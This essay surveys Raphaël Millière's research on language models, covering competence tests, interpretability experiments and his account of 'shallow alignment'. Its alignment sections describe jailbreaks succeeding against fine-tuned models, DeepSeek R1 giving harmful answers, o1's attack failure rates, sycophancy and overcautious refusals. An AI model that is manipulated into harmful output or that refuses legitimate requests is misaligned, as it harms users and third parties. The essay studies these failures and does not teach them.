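A model may also need more computation. One experimental model can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. It had to complete a sentence in which someone making lamps by putting glow sticks into jars needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few passes, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

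The second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to accept that a model performs well but deny that it is really competent because it doesn't work the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf's example is addition. Most people add on paper column by column and carry the one. A network might instead estimate the rough size of the total, work out the last digit separately, and combine the two. If this works for numbers outside its training data, Millière and Rathkopf would say that the network can add. A network with a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. They judge competence by how general the method is, whether or not it resembles ours.

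### Does this excuse every failure?

One worry is that defenders of language models can now explain away any bad result. Millière and Buckner raise a similar worry about linguistics, where theorists have sometimes blamed inconvenient data on performance without independent evidence.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that an extra demand excuses a model's failure only if it meets two conditions. The demand must actually make the model do worse, which an experiment can check, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability under study. Ideally, researchers should then look inside the model to see whether the failure comes from parts that play no role when the model succeeds.

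These tests are easy to apply to the grammar example, but harder to apply to a dispute about analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues had found that GPT-3 could solve letter puzzles, such as working out how one string of letters changes and changing another the same way. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell later shuffled the alphabet, the models did much worse. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb. They add that people must also track positions but find it easy, especially when they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

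Counting less clearly passes the second test here, since finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order seems to be part of the puzzle. Outsiders also can't look inside a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers can still check whether the failure disappears when the model gets help only with counting. So the answer limits excuses, but in difficult cases people will disagree about where one ability ends and another begins.

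### How a small network learned to follow variables

In a 2024 study with Safoora Yousefi and three others, Millière measured how the internal states of two language models changed when the prompt contained examples of a task. These changes correlated with improvements in the answers, according to the abstract on Millière's research page. But a correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information in its internal states. In the survey, Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might read the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what information it uses.

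Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) did this in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, using a small transformer that they trained from scratch. Variable binding means linking a name to a value, as when a programmer writes "b = 8". Critics of neural networks have long thought that binding requires something like a computer's memory, with a labelled place for each value.

Each of the 500,000 programs in the study had 16 lines of assignments and a final line that asked for the value of one variable. If the program contained "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" and the last line asked for z, the network had to follow three steps back to 8. The chains were one to four steps long, and other assignments served as distractions. The network had 37.8 million adjustable settings, tiny by the standards of language models. It learned in three phases:

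| Training steps | Accuracy | How the network answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | With a digit, but hardly better than a random one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | About 56% | Mostly with the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99% | By following the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase often worked because longer chains tended to start near the top of the program. By the end of training, the network was more than 99.9% accurate on programs it had never seen.

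To find out how the trained network did this, the team ran it on a program and then on a copy that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied the internal state at one point in the second run into the same point in the first. If the answer switched to the new number, that point carried the information. This let them trace the number from line to line along the chain through the network's layers. One component helped with both the second and the third step, which suggests a general method rather than a separate one for each. The team also found separate parts of the internal state for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only these parts changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

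The network never dropped its first-line shortcut. When the number was on the first line, the network usually still sent it straight to the end, and it followed the chain only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. This was surprising because researchers often describe networks as discarding such shortcuts once they find a real solution.

The interventions are much stronger evidence than the accuracy figures alone, but they don't explain everything. In programs with four steps, the trace disappeared after the second step, although the network still got the answers right. The result also comes from a network that saw nothing but these programs. (Other researchers have found signs of variable binding in language models trained on ordinary text.)

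A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn might welcome the result, since a network that uses its internal state as a labelled memory looks rather like a symbol system. Wu and colleagues describe the work as a bridge between the two camps. But nobody built the memory in, and a theory of symbols would not have predicted the mixture of a general method and a leftover shortcut, so that theory doesn't fully explain this network.

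### Analogies in people and models

The other experiment compared models directly with people. For *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, including Millière and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, invented puzzles that were very unlikely to be in any model's training text. The *Journal of Memory and Language* published the paper in 2025. The team tested 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown, and seven language models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-405B, Falcon-40B and Pythia-12B. Newer models have since superseded all seven, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

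In the first study, a participant might see "square" paired with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and then have to complete "oval". The expected answer is c c, because an oval relates to a circle roughly as a rectangle relates to a square. In the second study, the symbols depended on facts about what each word refers to. For instance, an animal's number of legs might determine how many symbols to write, and whether it was a mammal might determine which symbol to use. To solve such a puzzle, participants have to work out which of the many things they know about dogs and spiders are relevant. Existing theories of analogy don't explain well how people do this.

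On the basic version of the first study, Pythia matched the expected answer 0% of the time, Falcon 10%, GPT-3 50% and Claude 2 60%. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama did not differ significantly from people. The table gives approximate scores for some of the other versions. It shows a range where the team reported a single range for several versions.

| Puzzle | People | Claude 3 | GPT-4 | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
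| Symbols only, no words | 90% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Longer puzzles that need the words | 70% | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| One category, such as mammal or not | 70% | 40–70% | 70% | 40–50% |
| Two categories | 40% | 40–70% | 70% | 40–50% |
| A number, such as legs | 60% | 40–70% | 20–30% | 40–50% |
| A number and a category | 50% | 40–70% | 20–30% | 20% |

Claude 3 did about as well as people throughout the second study, shown in the last four rows of the table. GPT-4 outperformed people on puzzles with two categories but did badly when it had to produce the right number of symbols. It also failed a simpler check on counting symbols, so Musker and colleagues attribute the bad results to poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf allow this kind of excuse, and the counting check supports it here.

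Other differences are harder to explain by a missing skill. When the team changed the order of the lines in a puzzle, people did about as well as before, but all three leading models got worse. When the team replaced the words with unrelated ones such as "banana" and "fireplace", people's scores fell by only about 15 percentage points, since they could ignore the words and look at the symbols. Claude 3 fell by about 50 points and GPT-4 by about 60, although both could solve the puzzles when there were no words. The human result is less certain because only 14 people took the two versions with random words, but the gap is large.

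The team concludes that people and models probably solve the puzzles in different ways. It draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes a way something could come about, and a *how-actually* explanation, which describes how it really does. The models' success suggests that an ability to draw analogies could emerge from general learning, mainly by predicting text, without machinery designed for analogy. Anyone who thinks that people need such machinery now has a heavier burden of proof. But the models are unlikely to show how people actually draw analogies, because they learn from far more words than a child ever hears and make mistakes where people don't.

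The results don't settle whether the models were competent. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, using a different method from humans doesn't count against a model if the method is general enough. The models' sensitivity to the order of the lines might mean that their method was not very general, or that something else interfered with a general method. Researchers would need interventions like those in the variable experiment to find out which. Claude 3 and GPT-4 were closed to outsiders, but Llama's settings were public, and the team considered models of that kind the most promising for such work.

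## Return to Oxford: alignment and interpretability, 2025 to 2026

Millière returned to Oxford in 2025 as an associate professor of philosophy and a tutorial fellow of Jesus College. He also has a post at the university's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Raphaël Millière*. He had been an Early Career Fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, since 2024. His recent work deals largely with how to tell a correct explanation of a neural network from a merely convincing one, and why people can still get language models to misbehave after developers have trained them not to.

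### Interpretability illusions

The fellowship project is about "interpretability illusions", explanations of a network's inner workings that are compelling but misleading. Millière thinks that researchers in mechanistic interpretability have made progress without agreeing on the field's basic concepts and methods. According to Schmidt Sciences, he aims to develop a framework for identifying and overcoming such illusions, which he will apply to how language models reason over variables. He studied the same topic in his experiment with Wu and Geiger on variable binding.

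*Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, a chapter Millière wrote with Buckner, explains one way the illusions arise. It distinguishes between decoding information from a network and showing that the network uses it. For example, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to get past the singular noun nearest the verb, so it may keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural. To check, a researcher can record the model's internal states for many sentences and train a probe, a small separate program, to guess from those states whether each subject is singular or plural. If the probe guesses correctly on new sentences, the information is there. But the model may not use it, and the probe may have picked up something that only tends to accompany plural subjects.

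The next step is to take the information away. The internal state is a vector, *h*, and a simple probe measures how far *h* points in a particular direction, *w*. If *w* has length one, the researcher can subtract that part:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

This probe can no longer detect number in the new vector. The model may have stored number in several directions, though, so the researcher trains another probe on *h*′, removes what it finds, and repeats until simple probes find nothing. She then runs the rest of the model from the altered state. If it makes more mistakes such as "the keys to the cabinet is", it was probably using the information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite an experiment in which erasing information about number impaired agreement.

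Damaging a network often makes it worse, so changing its internal state in both directions is a more informative test. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the language model BERT. In "The keys that the man holds are on the table", knowing that "are" lies outside the clause "that the man holds" helps to make it agree with "keys". The team changed BERT's internal state at the verb to encode that the verb was either inside or outside such a clause. If BERT uses this information, encoding the false position should increase agreement errors and encoding the true one should reduce them. Random damage would be unlikely to make the model more accurate.

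An internal state that the model uses must also be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. In the 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner describe a way to test for this. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The researcher checks whether a probe decodes the internal state as "plural" and, if so, shifts the state towards "singular". If the model then writes the correct verb, the original mistake probably came from a state that wrongly recorded the subject as plural. This test presupposes a theory of what the state is supposed to track, such as the one Millière developed with Coelho Mollo.

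Researchers can conclude too much from even a successful intervention. Othello-GPT, one of the networks that learned a board game from written records alone, seemed to have a map of the board and to use it. When researchers changed its internal record of a single square, its next moves became legal for the altered board. Later work, which Millière and Buckner also report, found a large collection of local rules in the network that sometimes conflict. The intervention result still holds, but it did not show that the network had one coherent method for tracking the game.

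Millière and Buckner accept that a network rarely matches a simple algorithm exactly, but they think an approximate explanation can still be valuable if it predicts what the network will do with new inputs and after new interventions. This standard seems sensible, and Othello-GPT shows why the new cases matter, but it doesn't specify how close the match has to be before an explanation stops being an illusion.

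### Two diagnoses of the alignment problem

Aligning an AI system means making its behaviour fit norms that people have chosen for it. Millière defines alignment by behaviour so that he doesn't have to decide whether a language model could have values of its own. He has given two explanations of why models that behave well in ordinary use still violate those norms when someone tries to make them do so.

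In *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), Millière mainly blamed in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the instructions or examples in its prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, but some research suggests that the network does something similar to a brief round of training as it reads. If so, a prompt can temporarily undo what fine-tuning achieved. Millière also identified conflicts between norms as a factor.

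On this view, developers can't remove the weakness without making language models less useful, because in-context learning makes the models so versatile. But Millière acknowledged that the research on brief internal training came mostly from small, simplified models and might not carry over to real ones.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that the central problem is that current models lack the ability to reason about conflicting norms. This makes the problem look more tractable than it did in 2023, because developers might solve it by adding an ability instead of giving one up. He therefore opposes relying on the removal of dangerous knowledge from models. Much of that knowledge has good uses, and models often need it to recognise harmful requests.

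### The argument for shallow alignment

Millière thinks helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are a reasonable minimum that people with different values could accept, but any two of these norms can conflict. Helping a user may harm someone else, and an accurate answer may contain dangerous information. A user may want agreement when they are wrong, and a model that always puts pleasing people first becomes sycophantic. Ranking harmlessness above the other two doesn't solve this, because an overcautious model also refuses legitimate requests.

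He then argues that preference fine-tuning gives a model habits but no way to decide between them. Fine-tuning rewards good answers to a range of sensitive requests, and the model learns to answer similar requests well. When a new situation triggers two habits at once, the wording of the request determines which is stronger. Millière calls this alignment shallow. He also cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the first few words of a model's answers to sensitive requests and leaves the underlying abilities in place. Developers can train a model to resist each trick they discover, but there will always be others they haven't discovered yet.

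People have habits too, but Millière thinks they can also weigh conflicting duties against each other. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross between a *prima facie* duty, which counts in favour of an action, and what someone ought to do *all things considered*. Someone who has promised to be somewhere has a duty to keep the promise, but if they could prevent a serious accident by breaking it, preventing the accident matters more. Many psychologists similarly distinguish fast, intuitive responses from slower reflection, which can notice a conflict and overrule the first response.

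This doesn't always work. Fraudsters exploit conflicts between people's duties, and people are easier to fool when they are hurried, stressed or upset. Millière uses these failures as evidence for his view, since they tend to occur when something keeps people from reflecting. An employee who has time to think can ask what would happen if she refused an urgent request, and whether she could help in a safer way.

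Millière concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but don't weigh the norms properly. He argues that failing to notice that a story is absurd can't fully explain their mistakes, because the conflict can remain even if everything the user says is plausible or true. Models can also usually recognise an implausible story when someone asks them about it directly.

### Why reasoning models did not settle it

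By 2025 developers were training models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which seemed similar to the deliberation Millière had found missing. He examined DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that shows its steps to the user, and found that it could still give harmful answers. Sometimes its written reasoning included a safety concern that the answer did not reflect. In another case the model refused in its final answer, but its visible reasoning already contained the material it was withholding.

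For Millière, real deliberation about norms requires at least four things:

- The model reliably notices when norms conflict, including in unfamiliar situations.
- It judges correctly how much each norm matters in the case at hand.
- It resolves the conflict by weighing these considerations on principle.
- It acts on the result.

R1's training had rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics. Millière infers that getting better at these problems doesn't automatically make a model better at weighing norms. His examples show that R1 could fail in this way, but not how often it did. They also come from a single model from early 2025, which newer systems have since surpassed.

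A fairer test is a model trained to reason about norms. OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train its model o1 to refer to the relevant written safety rules in its reasoning. A second model, given the rules, then graded the results, and further training reinforced the better ones. Millière reports that o1 became better at refusing harmful requests and also refused fewer legitimate ones. This is good evidence for his approach, because a model that had only become more cautious would have refused more legitimate requests too.

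On StrongReject, a standard test of resistance to misuse, o1 did better than the earlier GPT-4o but still failed against 28% of the most effective attacks. On a public testing platform, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. Millière calls the method promising but says it is too early to conclude that it solves the problem. The model might learn to weigh the reasons behind the rules, or it might only acquire a more elaborate habit of citing them. Testing it on conflicts that the written rules don't anticipate would help to show which.

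Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey gives a further reason for caution. It cites evidence that the content of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. These results are about solving problems, not safety, but they bear on Millière's last requirement. If the written steps don't determine what a model does, teaching it to write about safety rules may not make it follow them.

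### Is deliberation necessary?

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the training signal weakens as a response gets longer, so safety training never fully changes the model's preferences about the later parts. They look for words that the model favours less than it did before safety training, use these words to find where the learning is incomplete, and apply extra training there. On models from the Llama and Qwen families, this reduced the success rate of attacks by 48% to 98% while preserving general abilities.

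Bach and colleagues agree with Millière that safety training is too shallow, but their remedy doesn't teach a model to deliberate. This challenges his position, though at the lower end of the range about half of the previously successful attacks still succeed. The overall figures also don't show separately how well the models handle conflicts between norms. Millière had answered a similar objection about methods that change a model's internal states directly. He replied that they make models more robust but don't stop all attacks, and that they greatly increase refusals of harmless requests. Bach and colleagues report no such loss of general ability, so he would need a different reply to them.

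His work with Rathkopf makes the challenge harder to dismiss, because by their standard of competence, a model that reliably handled new conflicts would be well aligned even if nothing inside it resembled human reflection. Millière leaves some room for this, calling deliberation important and "perhaps even necessary" and agreeing that it wouldn't prevent every kind of attack.

The comparison with people also needs care because the conditions are unequal, as in the experiments that Millière and Rathkopf criticised. An employee can phone a colleague to check a story, while a chatbot often has only the text in front of it. A fraudster may get one chance with a person but thousands with a model. Some of the human advantage may come from these circumstances rather than from better reasoning. Millière does say AI systems should be more resistant than people, since they can do more harm.

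The argument that habits are not enough seems to me stronger than the argument that only deliberation will do.

Some companies keep their models' settings private for safety reasons, and some policymakers want to restrict their release. Millière argues that these measures are unlikely to prevent misuse while people can make the same models misbehave through an ordinary online service.

The paper won the American Philosophical Association's 2025 AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers. The selection committee praised its "detailed knowledge about language model training" and its contribution to normative questions about AI safety (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*). Millière said he hoped the research would help others develop more robust solutions.

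### Can language models reason?

*The Philosophy of Language Models*, which the journal *Philosophy Compass* accepted in May 2026, is the most recent broad statement of Millière's views. In it, he and Buckner return to the redescription fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a model can't reason because it only predicts the next word. They now identify two errors in this inference. It ignores fine-tuning, which later trains models for other purposes, and it confuses the goal of training with a full description of what the trained system does. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, but animals do many other things.

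Rejecting the fallacy doesn't show that models do reason. That depends partly on what reasoning is, and philosophers disagree about how much it requires:

| Account | What reasoning requires | How language models fare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Boghossian | The reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion | Doubtful, because models may not have beliefs at all |
| Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum | A logical rule operates on sentence-like internal states, whatever they are about | Still open, though small networks can learn something close |
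| Cameron Buckner | General procedures respond to structure, but need not be logical rules | Increasingly suggestive evidence in favour |

The last two accounts contrast reasoning with mere association. A model that writes "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" may have learned only that phrase, whereas someone who infers *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" can do the same whatever *p* and *q* are about. The variable-binding experiment provides some of the survey's best evidence that a network can learn a general procedure of this kind. The evidence is more mixed for language models trained on ordinary text. One study found a general mechanism for syllogisms that other parts of the model could override when a valid conclusion conflicted with information the model had learned about the world.

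Language models' behaviour is also uneven. Models that solved advanced mathematical problems could still fail at variations on the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. Sceptics take such mistakes as a sign of memorisation, but the mistakes alone can't show that a system doesn't reason, because people make reasoning errors too. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in language models.

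Millière and Buckner conclude that models can probably reason "in principle, if not in practice" on the less demanding accounts, but that the case remains tenuous on the most demanding ones. Millière had discussed related limits that January on a panel at the DLD conference in Munich. According to DLD, the panel's topic was how to overcome current systems' poor generalisation, need for large amounts of data and reliance on reasoning in language.

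The survey's main mathematical example is competition problems that require step-by-step proofs, but by late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. A model can't recall a proof that nobody has found, so these results make "if not in practice" look too cautious, at least for mathematics. They don't show what happens inside the models, or whether a model takes its premises to support its conclusion in Boghossian's sense. They also don't refute Millière's point about alignment, since a proof is an answer that someone can check.

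### Agency and consciousness

The survey ends with systems that connect a language model to tools, memory and other software so that it can act. Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner think many of these systems arguably qualify. For a system to have desires, Butlin thinks it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning, but designers usually supply the goals of today's agents.

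Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. On his account, language models pursue goals but have little independence or direct effect on the world. Millière and Buckner therefore describe them as closer to passive tools than to actors that take initiative. This fits a chatbot that waits for questions better than a system that carries out a long task with its own tools.

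Agency doesn't imply consciousness, and Millière and Buckner are more sceptical about consciousness. They report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. In one study, however, 67% of American adults attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more did so more readily.

Some researchers think no computer could be conscious, because they believe consciousness depends on the detailed workings of living bodies. Others think the right kind of machine could be, but that language models lack features that leading theories of consciousness require. One is recurrent processing, in which later stages of a system feed back into earlier ones. Another is a global workspace, which makes information from separate parts of a system available to all of them.

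Engineers could in principle add the missing features. David Chalmers suggested that they might build systems with senses, bodies and a unified form of agency within a decade, and Butlin and his colleagues found no obvious technical barrier to meeting the requirements of the leading theories. Such a system would persuade people who accept those theories, but not those who think consciousness needs a living body. Millière and Buckner don't try to settle that dispute. They add in a note that even if conscious AI is possible, it doesn't follow that anyone should build it.
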